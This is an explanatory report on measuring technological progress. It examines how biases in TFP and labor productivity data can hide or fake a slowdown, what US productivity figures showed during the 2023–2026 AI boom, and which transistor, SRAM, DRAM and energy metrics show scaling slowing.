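Basu, Fernald and Kimball used annual data for each industry to estimate how much output changes with hours per worker, beyond the direct effect of the hours themselves. Because better technology might also change working hours, they relied on changes in hours caused by shifts in demand. If the estimate for an industry is 1, a 1 percent fall in hours per worker goes with a further 1 percent fall in output, caused by lower effort and idle machines. If the industry's measured TFP falls 0.5 percent that year, its utilization-adjusted TFP has risen 0.5 percent.

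The quarterly US series applies these industry estimates to current data on hours. The correction can reverse the sign of TFP growth. In the year to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed, ordinary TFP grew 1.1 percent while the adjusted version fell 0.42 percent.

The correction removes only business-cycle changes in utilization. Before using the data on hours per worker, Fernald filters out slow movements and keeps only swings that last between two quarters and eight years. A slower decline in utilization therefore stays in the adjusted series, where it looks like a decline in technology. For example, if utilization fell 5 percent over ten years, it would lower TFP growth by half a percentage point a year.

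The adjusted series also changes a great deal when Fernald updates it. In *Differences in Quarterly Utilization-Adjusted TFP by Vintage*, Sims found that the latest edition available at the time had a correlation of less than 0.6 with earlier ones, so an earlier edition could account for less than 36 percent of the variation in the later one. An early warning based on this series has to allow for changes in the method as well as in the underlying data.

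The quarterly series leaves out the annual method's corrections for market power and for shifts of resources between industries, because those corrections require detailed data that arrive only after a long delay.

### Market power and the movement of resources

The income shares in growth accounting are accurate only if markets are competitive. A firm with market power hires fewer workers than a competitive firm would, since selling more would push its price down. Its last worker adds more than the wage, so income shares understate how much output extra workers and machines produce. The difference ends up in TFP. Fernald's equations imply that

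measured TFP growth = technology growth + change in utilization + (μ − 1) × input growth

where μ is the price of a product divided by the cost of making one more unit, and input growth is the weighted growth of capital and labor. If prices are 10 percent above that cost, μ is 1.1. A fall in input growth from 3 to 1 percent a year then lowers TFP growth by 0.2 points, even if technology keeps improving at the same rate. That is small compared with the fall of 1.24 points in the mid-2000s, but it makes any slump in hiring and investment look partly technological.

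Market power may also waste some of the gains from new technology. Syverson's talk *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (2018) lists as one possible explanation that the benefits are real, but firms spend heavily to capture or protect them.

Moving workers between firms can have a larger effect. Suppose that half of an economy's 100 workers are at firms that produce $100,000 per worker and half are at firms that produce $50,000. Total output is $7.5 million. If ten workers move from the less productive firms to the more productive ones, output rises to $8 million, almost 7 percent more, even though output per worker hasn't changed at any firm. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.65 points a year to TFP growth. When the movement stops, TFP growth falls by the same amount, which looks like a technological slowdown.

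Something like this may have happened in the United States. In *Why is productivity slowing down?* (2022), Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues used David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi's method to divide TFP growth into technology and allocative efficiency, meaning how well the economy distributes resources among firms. They found that allocative efficiency accounted for roughly half of the fall in TFP growth between 1997–2005 and 2006–2014. On that estimate, technology's contribution to growth fell about half as much as TFP growth did.

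The estimate depends on firms' markups, the amounts by which their prices exceed their costs. Nobody observes these directly, and economists disagree about what high markups mean. Some take them as a sign of barriers to competition. Others think unusually productive firms have high markups because their costs are low, which could be good for productivity.

### Slow adoption

TFP reflects the technology that firms actually use, which is usually older than the best available. Suppose the best technology improves 2 percent a year and the average firm is always ten years behind it. TFP then also grows 2 percent a year. If the lag lengthens from ten years to fifteen over a decade, the average firm gains only five years' worth of progress in that time, so TFP growth halves even though the best technology is improving as fast as before.

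Slow adoption can also hide a real slowdown. If the frontier stops improving and the adoption lag stays at ten years, TFP keeps growing 2 percent a year for another decade while firms adopt existing inventions. TFP growth falls only after that, and economists then need years of further data to detect the change.

Cowen and Southwood point out that new technologies now reach other countries much sooner than they once did. Firms still have to reorganize around them, however. A review by Martin Baily and colleagues in the International Productivity Monitor shows how hard it can be to measure even current adoption. In a Census Bureau survey, about 17 percent of US firms used AI in March 2026, while a McKinsey survey put the share at 88 percent in November 2025. The Census sample represents all US firms, most of them small, and McKinsey's consists largely of big corporations.

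If slow adoption were the main cause of a slowdown, the leading firms would keep improving while the others fell behind. Lashkari and Pearce tested this on US manufacturing in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*. TFP growth in the sector dropped from about 1.3 percent a year in 1987–2007 to near zero in 2010–2022. They treated the top tenth of firms in each industry as leaders. When they ranked firms by employment or revenue, leaders and followers slowed alike, which is evidence against slow adoption as the main cause.

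When Lashkari and Pearce ranked firms by productivity instead, the leaders kept growing and the followers stagnated. They give this result less weight because the most productive firms are small and contribute little to the total. That is reasonable for explaining the manufacturing total. But the most productive firms are arguably the best guide to the frontier, and even they slowed substantially in the industries that had previously grown fastest. The frontier probably advanced more slowly in some important manufacturing industries, and other firms probably fell further behind it.

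### Do free and improved digital goods hide growth?

Productivity may have slowed less than measured. Smartphones and social networks spread quickly after 2004, and people spend a lot of time on free online services. GDP values goods at market prices, so these services add very little to it. If statisticians also miss improvements in quality, they overstate inflation and therefore understate output. Both errors could make productivity appear to slow just as digital goods became widespread.

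*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) calculates how much output would have to be missing from GDP to explain the slowdown. If labor productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, US GDP in late 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. The paper compares this gap with estimates of what internet access is worth to users beyond the price they pay. Most, updated to 2015, were between $17 billion and $132 billion a year. The highest, which counts the value of time spent online, came to $842 billion in new benefits since 2004 even with generous assumptions about that value, less than a third of the gap.

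The industries that produce digital technology are also too small to account for the missing output. Syverson defined them broadly enough to include film studios and telephone companies. Their officially measured real output grew 64 percent between 2004 and 2015. It would have had to reach almost five times its 2004 level to supply all the missing output.

Countries with small technology sectors slowed too. Labor productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 countries that Syverson examined, from an average of 2.58 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.38 percent in the following decade. The fall was no larger in countries where more households had broadband or where digital industries made up more of the economy. Cowen and Southwood use the same argument, but the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak, and the comparison of sizes is more convincing. Syverson's broadband estimate has such a wide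 margin of error that an extra 30 percentage points of broadband access could go with an additional half a percentage point of slowdown.

Syverson's last test compared total income with total output, which should be equal. If companies paid workers to make products that they then gave away, measured income would exceed measured output. Income did exceed output after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year. However, the gap first appeared in 1998, in the middle of a productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits, not wages.

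Some growth is certainly missing from the statistics, but this can explain a slowdown only if more is missing than before. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, checked this by applying the same corrections to the periods before and after productivity slowed. They used better price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software, and counted more kinds of intangible investment, such as spending on organization.

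| US business sector, growth per year (%) | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor productivity, published | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Labor productivity, corrected | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |
| TFP, published | 1.82 | 0.49 | 1.33 |
| TFP, corrected | 1.74 | 0.37 | 1.37 |

The corrections make the slowdown in labor productivity larger. Official prices for computers and communications equipment were somewhat less accurate after 2004 than before, but by then the United States made far less of this equipment. Domestic production fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014. TFP barely changes because faster improvement in computers raises both the output of the firms that make them and the capital of the firms that use them. In another test, Byrne and colleagues assumed that, only after 2004, true software prices fell 5 percentage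 points a year faster than the official index. This assumption added just 0.1 percentage points to labor productivity growth and left TFP almost unchanged. The slowdown also appears in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as retail, utilities and most of manufacturing.

Byrne and colleagues would leave most of the benefit from free services out of productivity. They compare using such services to playing soccer with one's children. In both, people combine something they bought with their own free time to produce something they enjoy. This makes them better off, but doesn't mean firms produce more from the same inputs. The argument is a sound defense of TFP as a measure of market production, but it is less helpful for someone who uses TFP to track technology, because a better search engine is a technological advance whether or not anyone pays for it. Even so, the estimate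 they cite for these gains is only about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

Cowen and Southwood add that the first slowdown began in 1973, long before the modern technology sector existed. This rules out digital goods as the cause of that slowdown, though not as a contributor after 2004. They also note that GDP omits unpaid household work, whose value fell from about 37 percent of GDP in 1965 to 23 percent in 2017. As people moved from housework to paid jobs, GDP overstated growth because it counted their new output but not what they had stopped producing at home.

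Goldin and colleagues put the total effect of mismeasurement at 0.21 points of a 1.61-point slowdown in US labor productivity, or about an eighth.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a kind of mismeasurement that comes and goes with each major technology. Firms that adopt a new technology must also retrain staff, redesign their procedures and adapt their software. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and raises output later, but company accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary expense and GDP leaves it out. As a result, workers seem to be producing less at first, and output later rises without any visible cause.

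A hypothetical economy has unchanging technology and 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, five of them reorganize their firms instead of making goods. Each worker-year of reorganization permanently raises annual output by 0.2 units, starting the following year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganizing | Measured output | Measured TFP growth (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
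| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 96 | +1.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 102 | +6.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 102 | 0 |

True TFP growth is zero every year, but measured growth is too low in year 1 and too high in years 2 and 3. Measured growth minus true growth therefore dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly tracing the letter J when plotted over time.

Firms invest as much in year 2 as in year 1, yet measured growth is no longer too low. The statistics understate growth only while the uncounted investment is increasing, not whenever it is high. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, express the gap as

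measured − corrected TFP growth = θ × measured TFP growth − θ × (growth of intangible investment − growth of capital)

where θ is intangible investment as a share of output, once output includes it.

They estimated the uncounted investment from the market value of listed firms in five countries between 2006 and 2020. If an extra dollar of software went with three extra dollars of market value, for example, they attributed the other two to training, reorganization and other spending that accompanied the software. They did the same for research and development and for organizational capital, which they built up from part of firms' overhead costs.

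They found that the standard figures understated US TFP growth for almost the entire period, by as much as 1.6 points in 2019. Software alone accounted for up to 1.4 points. The effects were much smaller in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and close to zero in Japan.

The 1.6-point gap is a peak and would be hard to sustain. If intangible investment is 10 percent of output and measured TFP grows 1 percent a year, the formula gives a gap that large only when intangible investment grows 17 percentage points a year faster than capital. At that pace, intangible investment would double relative to capital in less than five years.

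The method also assumes that financial markets value intangible capital correctly. A company's market value can far exceed its recorded assets because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and the method would count the excess as intangible capital in either case. This particularly matters for the US estimate, since some of the American companies with the most software also have a lot of market power.

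The software data are also rough. Bounfour and colleagues did not have software figures for each firm, so they multiplied each firm's total assets by the average ratio of software to assets in its industry, then added an allowance for software subscriptions based on a survey of Japanese companies. Two firms of the same size in the same industry get nearly the same figure, however much software each owns. Part of the value that the method assigns to software may therefore come from other differences between large and small firms.

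When the estimate for a country implied no uncounted investment, they usually replaced it with the estimate for all five countries combined. This makes a J-curve easier to find, but the US estimates didn't need replacing, and their conclusions didn't change when they assumed zero uncounted investment instead. The difference between the United States and the other countries is therefore more credible than the exact size of the US effect. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's own estimate for software was half as large, peaking at 0.7 points after 2006.

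Even if the 2026 estimate is right, the J-curve poorly explains why the slowdown began around 2005. The largest gap came in 2019, and the corrections by Byrne and colleagues, which include some intangibles, leave the fall in TFP growth after 2004 almost unchanged. Uncounted investment more plausibly hid some growth in the late 2010s.

The same theory is also a reason for caution when productivity speeds up. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a claim that the United States was moving into the J-curve's "harvest phase." In that phase, measured TFP grows faster than true TFP, so a rise in the official figures may reflect returns on earlier investment rather than faster improvement in technology now. Since the theory can explain both weak and strong figures, it is useful only with an independent estimate of the uncounted investment.

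### False slowdowns and hidden ones

Each of these errors can work in either direction, depending on what is changing at the time.

| Source of error | Produces a false slowdown when | Hides a real slowdown when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilization | Demand weakens | Demand recovers |
| Market power | Hiring and investment slow | Hiring and investment speed up |
| Movement between firms | Earlier gains from better allocation run out | Workers and capital move to more productive firms |
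| Adoption | The average firm falls further behind the frontier | Firms catch up with existing technology |
| Free or improved goods | Statisticians miss a growing amount of output | Statisticians miss less than before |
| Intangible investment | Firms rapidly increase uncounted investment | The increase ends and earlier investment pays off |

Utilization is the most likely cause of a false alarm lasting a few years, and the quarterly correction removes part of its effect. Over a decade, slower gains from moving resources between firms are a more serious possibility, because they may account for half of the mid-2000s fall in TFP growth. Free digital goods probably explain only a small part of that fall.

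Adoption and intangible investment are the factors most likely to hide a real slowdown, and they can do so at the same time. If a technology stopped improving just as firms finished reorganizing around it, those firms would return staff to ordinary production and collect the gains from their earlier investment, while the existing technology continued to spread. Measured TFP growth could therefore rise for several years after the technology stopped improving.

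## What have productivity figures shown during the AI boom?

The years since 2023 are a good test of productivity data because other evidence shows that AI improved quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models about three times more efficient each year. It also cites METR's finding that new models complete longer and longer software tasks. Economists probably could not have inferred this progress from the productivity statistics alone. Labor productivity has grown at a healthy but ordinary rate, and utilization-adjusted TFP fell slightly over the year to mid-2026.

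### Labor productivity

Output per hour rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as output grew 3.7 percent and hours grew 0.1 percent, according to ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026, unit labour costs decline* (2026).

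Labor productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. That earlier period was weak, and the recent rate is only slightly above the average since 1947, which the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts at 2.1 percent.

Even the improvement is statistically uncertain. Annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its average over less than seven years has a standard deviation of almost 0.6 points. The increase of 0.7 points is about 1.2 standard deviations, below the 1.96 that a conventional significance test requires. Starting the comparison in 2022 gives a larger increase, from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent, but it covers so few years that the increase is still only about 1.3 standard deviations. It also means choosing the start date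 after seeing the data.

The latest quarters are especially uncertain because the Bureau has revised them so much.

| Quarter | Earlier figure (%, annual rate) | Later figure (%, annual rate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.8 (March 2026) | 1.6 (August 2026) |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.3 (before August 2026) | 0.8 (August 2026) |
| 2026 Q2 | 1.4 (August 2026) | 2.1 (November 2026) |
| 2026 Q3 | 3.6 (November 2026) | – |

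The Bureau of Labor Statistics' March figure showed strong productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025. The first figure for the second quarter of 2026 was half as high, but later figures show faster growth in that quarter than in the last quarter of 2025.

The 3.6 percent figure will probably change too. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* reported it on November 5, and economists had expected 2.8 percent. Almost three weeks later, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). If the whole revision came from nonfarm business, which produces about 76 percent of GDP, and the estimate of hours worked stays the same, productivity growth for the quarter would rise to about 4.8 percent.

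Pay and consumption, which helped Kahn and Rich's model detect earlier changes sooner, are harder to interpret this time. Real hourly pay rose only 1.0 percent over the year, about half as much as productivity. But labor's share of output has fallen to 53 percent, the lowest since 1947 according to ANI, so pay may understate the trend. Consumption could overstate it, because households may be spending gains that the economy has not yet made. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson says that enthusiasm about AI has raised share prices and therefore household spending, according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*.

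### TFP and utilization

The latest edition of the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series dates from August 10, 2026, so it doesn't include the strong third quarter. The last column below gives the average of the four quarters.

| Growth (%, annual rate) | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor productivity | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.04 |
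| TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 | 1.10 |
| Utilization | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 | −0.42 |

In the second quarter of 2026, TFP fell at an annual rate of 0.34 percent. Firms were using their workers and machines more intensively, which by itself should have raised TFP at a rate of 1.85 percent. Adjusted for this more intensive use, TFP fell at a rate of 2.19 percent.

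Higher utilization also accounts for most of the year's growth in labor productivity, contributing 1.51 of the 2.04 percentage points. Capital deepening and labor quality added about 0.95 points, and a decline in adjusted TFP subtracted 0.42.

AI may be partly responsible for the higher utilization. Jefferson said that building data centers was "putting upward pressure on resource utilization and the general price level." Construction firms and equipment makers work harder to meet the demand, which raises ordinary TFP without making anyone more efficient. The utilization adjustment is supposed to remove this effect, but it does so imperfectly.

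The fall of 0.42 percent is only about half a standard deviation below the low-growth regime's average of 0.5 percent, so it doesn't mean that technology got worse. Four-quarter averages of adjusted TFP growth have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The figure will also probably be revised upward. The Bureau's November revision raised second-quarter labor productivity growth by 0.7 points because output was stronger. If the estimates of inputs didn't change, TFP growth in that quarter would rise by about as much, and the four-quarter fall in adjusted TFP would shrink to about 0.25 percent.

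### The odds of a high-growth regime

The San Francisco Fed's regime model estimates the probability that the United States is in a high-growth regime. At the end of 2025, that probability was 57 percent based on labor productivity but 21 percent based on utilization-adjusted TFP.

Two weak quarters have followed. The adjusted TFP figures for the first half of 2026 would reduce the 21 percent to about 10 percent, if we use the regime averages and quarterly noise that Foerster and Matthes published in 2021 and ignore the small chance of a switch between regimes. This calculation is rough because the Fed's updated model may use somewhat different values.

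Abdelrahman and Foerster, who ran the model, see the gap between the two probabilities as a reason for cautious optimism. In the 1990s, labor productivity also began to grow faster than TFP around mid-1996, before the boom was obvious, and the model gives similarly mixed results when it uses data only up to 1997. They suggest that firms are investing heavily in AI now because they expect it to pay off soon. The investment would raise labor productivity first, through capital deepening, and TFP later.

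However, capital deepening also speeds up when firms hire fewer people, and employment growth has been close to zero for three years. Some of the gap between labor productivity and TFP may therefore come from slow hiring.

In a speech reported in Reuters' *Fed’s Williams* (2026), John Williams, president of the New York Fed, called identifying structural change in real time "extraordinarily difficult." He added that because people's expectations adjust slowly, the economy is likely to respond at first to a permanent increase in productivity growth as if it were temporary.

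### Is the pickup due to AI?

Carollo and colleagues think that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far. Productivity growth rose, but they find that the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still don't use AI intensively, or at all. The researchers completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest figures.

The timing is good evidence that AI didn't start the pickup in productivity growth, but weaker evidence about what has sustained it. An earlier cause, such as firms reorganizing after the pandemic, could have faded just as AI began to contribute, keeping total growth steady.

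*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes overstaffing as a cause of the rise in output per hour. According to Luck, firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound. When demand was slow to recover, they gradually let hours shrink relative to output, which raised output per hour. This kind of gain ends once firms have no surplus workers left.

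Luck's growth accounting shows that labor input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output has grown at about the same rate. The slower labor growth is enough to account for the whole pickup in TFP. But this is true almost by construction, because with output growth unchanged and a labor share of two thirds, a 1.3-point fall in labor growth adds nearly 0.9 points to TFP growth, whatever caused the fall. Labor-saving technology would produce the same result. Luck replies that capital growth also slowed, which would be odd if firms were investing heavily to replace labor, unless the statistics badly undercount intangible capital.

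Comparing industries is a better test, because AI and surplus labor should have affected different ones. Luck used six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None predicted which industries reduced their growth in hours worked after 2022, or where productivity accelerated. Industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 did reduce hours growth the most, even when Luck included the AI measures in the same regression.

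This makes surplus labor a plausible explanation for much of the early pickup in productivity. But the detailed industry data end in 2024, so the test provides little evidence about the more capable models of 2025 and 2026. CSIS claims only to rule out effects large enough to change productivity across whole industries by 2024.

In an analysis for the Kansas City Fed, *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) did find that productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI. The two results may differ because an industry can be exposed to AI, meaning that its tasks suit the technology, without having adopted much of it. It is also unclear whether adoption caused the faster growth, since growing industries may find it easier to invest in new tools. Adoption explained little of the change in aggregate productivity, and a small number of industries accounted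 for most of the gains.

The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, is the most promising place to look for an AI effect. Its output per worker grew 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.17 percent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). The sector's growth was about 6 points above its average of 7.68 percent a year since 2010. If the sector produced 5 percent of GDP, those extra 6 points would add 0.3 points to national growth.

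That would be a large contribution, but output per worker is a poor measure of efficiency in this sector. Data centers have a lot of expensive equipment and few staff. A company that doubles its servers can nearly double its output per worker without using either the servers or the staff more efficiently.

### How good is the comparison with the 1990s?

Luck rejects the comparison with the 1990s boom because output growth has barely changed in the current episode. Between 1995 and 2000, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year, from a norm of 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. Luck also rejects a comparison with 1987–1995, when personal computers were already common in offices but had not yet raised productivity much, because hours were rising then and are falling now.

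Hours worked in the business sector were flat in 2024 and rose 0.3 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they grew very slowly but did not fall. The comparison of output with the 1990s uses revised figures for that decade, whereas economists in January 1997 had earlier figures showing that productivity growth had recently slowed. The statistics for 2026 haven't been through the same revisions yet.

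Still, the similarity Abdelrahman and Foerster found is weak evidence of a boom, because temporary upturns can look the same and there has been only one comparable boom in recent decades.

Policymakers are divided as well. Federal Reserve Chairman Kevin Warsh said in November 2026 that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. Many of his colleagues do not share this optimism, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. The Fed's Jefferson expects AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually," and said a few days after Warsh's speech that productivity gains would ease price pressures only "in the future," according to CNA's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*. These disagreements are mostly about what AI will do next, so current productivity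 figures can't resolve them.

Federal budget projections depend on productivity growth, and in February 2026 the CBO included an expected gain from AI in its baseline forecast for the first time. The CBO estimates that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points lower would add roughly $300 billion to federal deficits over ten years. CSIS calculates that borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher if the labor-driven part of the recent acceleration in productivity growth disappeared.

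### Why AI could improve so fast without moving TFP

Frontier AI advanced while adjusted TFP stayed flat. The technology was new, most firms used little of it, and much of the equipment was still under construction. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* adds that firms may have been buying and learning new tools instead of rethinking how they work. Even firms that found AI useful reported few transformative gains.

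AI's effect on productivity growth could be small. If, for example, people used AI in a fifth of all working hours after three years, and it made those hours 5 percent more productive, the whole economy would be 1 percent more productive. That would add about a third of a percentage point a year to TFP growth. With a yearly scatter of 1.7 points, detecting an effect of that size would take about 200 years, according to the detection formula. This example may overstate the gain, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some of the data rest on the same assumption.

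TFP may still have been accurate for the economy as a whole. Other technologies may have improved slowly, and the figures might have been worse without AI. But a national average is not enough to infer that one young technology had stalled.

A future fall in TFP would be nearly as hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress has slowed, and then sees a weak year for TFP. If weak years occur 50 percent of the time when AI is improving quickly and 55 percent when it isn't, the forecaster should raise the estimate only to about 22 percent. These percentages are made up, but the experience of 2023–2026 suggests that the real rates of weak years in the two cases are also close.

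The end of the data center boom is a likely source of a false alarm about a technological slowdown. Demand for construction and equipment would drop, lowering utilization and with it ordinary TFP, even if the best models kept improving for some time. Lower spending on chips could eventually slow AI progress, but investment figures would show that more directly than TFP.

TFP should become more informative if AI spreads through the economy. Carollo and colleagues expect AI's effects to be large and persistent eventually. If AI added one percentage point a year to TFP growth and that contribution then disappeared, the loss would take about 23 years to detect under the formula, compared with 200 in the earlier example. Slow adoption could also delay the fall in TFP growth by years.

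## Has transistor scaling slowed, and by which measure?

Transistor data are much less noisy than TFP data and are not revised for years, so a large change in growth should be visible within a few years. Choosing what to measure is harder, because quantities that used to improve together now improve at different rates. The number of transistors per chip is still growing quickly, but logic circuits are getting denser at less than half the historical rate for chips, on-chip memory has hardly become denser since 2020, and improvement in energy efficiency slowed in the 2000s.

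### Why node names are not data

The numbers in process node names are the industry's most familiar measure of scaling, but also the least useful. According to James's *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, each new node for decades reduced a chip's linear dimensions by about 30 percent, which halved the area of a given circuit (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and doubled density. Companies kept reducing the numbers in the names at roughly this rate after the dimensions stopped keeping pace.

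The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, lists the names next to real dimensions. Metal half-pitch is half the distance between the centers of neighboring wires. Gate pitch is the distance between neighboring gates, the parts that switch transistors on and off. The figures below come from its *Lithography* (2020), so the later rows are forecasts.

| Year | Node name | Metal half-pitch (nm) | Gate pitch (nm) | Gate length (nm) |
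| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | "7" | 18 | 54 | 20 |
| 2020 | "5" | 15 | 48 | 18 |
| 2022 | "3" | 12 | 45 | 16 |
| 2025 | "2.1" | 10 | 42 | 14 |
| 2028 | "1.5" | 8 | 40 | 12 |
| 2031 | "1.0 eq" | 8 | 40 | 12 |
| 2034 | "0.7 eq" | 8 | 40 | 12 |

If the "7" and "3" in the node names were lengths, density would have risen by a factor of (7/3)², or 5.4, but the wire and gate spacing in the table imply a factor of 1.8. From 2028 to 2034, the number in the node name halves while none of the three dimensions changes.

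Node names are also unreliable for comparing companies. Intel's 18A node, nominally 1.8 nanometers, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometers, while TSMC's N3, nominally 3 nanometers, has a smaller one, 45 nanometers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

### Transistors per chip

Chipmakers can fit more transistors on a chip by making it bigger, but an ordinary die, or single piece of silicon, cannot exceed 858 square millimeters. This is the reticle limit, the largest area that a standard lithography machine can expose at a time when it prints the circuit pattern. Chipmakers get around the limit by joining several dies in one package. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin accelerator has 336 billion transistors because it combines two dies of about the maximum size with two smaller ones.

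TSMC already produces packages 5.5 times the area of the reticle limit (TSMC 2026). It plans a version 14 times the limit for 2028, big enough for about ten large computing dies and twenty stacks of memory. If it meets that schedule, maximum package area will grow about 60 percent a year for two years. Transistor density has never sustained growth that fast, and larger packages don't require denser transistors.

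Packaging of this kind is a technological advance and is useful for fitting more computing into one machine, but most of the extra transistors come from using more silicon. A chart of transistors per chip could therefore keep rising on trend for years after transistors stopped shrinking.

### Logic density

Designers build a chip's logic circuits, which do its calculations, from small ready-made blocks called standard cells. A common proxy for the area that logic needs is cell height multiplied by gate pitch, the distance between neighboring transistor gates. Density can therefore rise when cells get shorter, even if gate pitch stays the same.

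The Belgian research organization imec expects most future progress to come this way. Tom's Hardware reports that imec's roadmap reduces the gate pitch from 48 nanometers in today's generation to 42 around 2030, then keeps it there until the mid-2030s. Cell height falls from 132 nanometers to 64. Multiplying the two dimensions implies that logic would become 2.65 times as dense between the A14 generation in 2028 and the A3 generation in 2038, growing about 10 percent a year and doubling every seven years.

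Even this slower path depends on a design called CFET, which stacks the two types of transistor a circuit needs instead of placing them side by side. Imec expects CFETs to become a candidate for production around 2033. In early 2024, SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, projected them for around 2029.

### On-chip and main memory

Static random-access memory (SRAM) stores data on the same chip as the logic, usually with a six-transistor cell for each bit. According to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026), the cell takes up about 0.021 square micrometers on TSMC's N5, N3 and N2 nodes, so it has essentially not shrunk across these three generations.

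SRAM density still rose a little, by 6 percent from N5 to N3E (the second version of N3) and by 11 percent from N3E to N2, according to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P*. This is because a block of memory also contains circuits that read and write the cells. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that on N2, twice as many cells can share one of the wires connecting them to these circuits, so the circuits take up less room.

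Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, notes that TSMC's 7-nanometer node stored 25 megabits per square millimeter in cells of 0.027 square micrometers, so the cells filled 67.5 percent of the area. TSMC's *Memory* gives 38.1 megabits per square millimeter and a cell of 0.021 square micrometers for N2, which raises the share to 80 percent. With cells of that size, this method could raise density to only about 48 megabits per square millimeter, even if the supporting circuits took up no room.

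That is TSMC's target for its next full node, A14, which is supposed to have 28 percent denser SRAM than N2. Real memory needs supporting circuits, so the target requires a smaller cell. Comptoir Hardware, citing the South Korean outlet ETNews, reports that the cell will fall below 0.017 square micrometers, which would end the long stall in SRAM cell size.

Confusing the memory cell with the whole memory block can produce a false report of progress. Before N2's launch, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported that the N2 cell had shrunk to about 0.0175 square micrometers. The mistake probably arose from assuming that the entire density gain came from smaller cells, which gives that figure.

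Main memory, or DRAM, is on separate chips, and its density growth slowed much earlier. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, and the charge has to be large enough to read. The amount of charge a capacitor can hold depends on its surface area, so manufacturers had to make capacitors taller as they made them narrower. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a 2021 essay by the blogger Veedrac, predicted that they would be about 100 times as tall as they were wide relatively soon. It said DRAM stagnated around 2010. Density has since doubled about once a decade, or 7 percent a year. As with logic, manufacturers now stack finished memory chips, which puts more memory in a package without making each layer denser.

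### Energy per operation

The energy needed to switch a transistor shows an earlier and clearer slowdown than density. The Shape of Code fitted two exponential curves to data on switching energy. Energy falls about 41 percent a year on the earlier curve, e^(−0.52 × years), and about 20 percent a year on the later one, e^(−0.22 × years). The time needed to halve the energy rose from 1.3 years to 3.2 because Dennard scaling ended.

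Recent company figures suggest still slower progress, though they describe whole circuits rather than single transistors. TSMC (2025) aims for its A14 node to use up to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed, or about 11 percent less per year over the three years between the two nodes.

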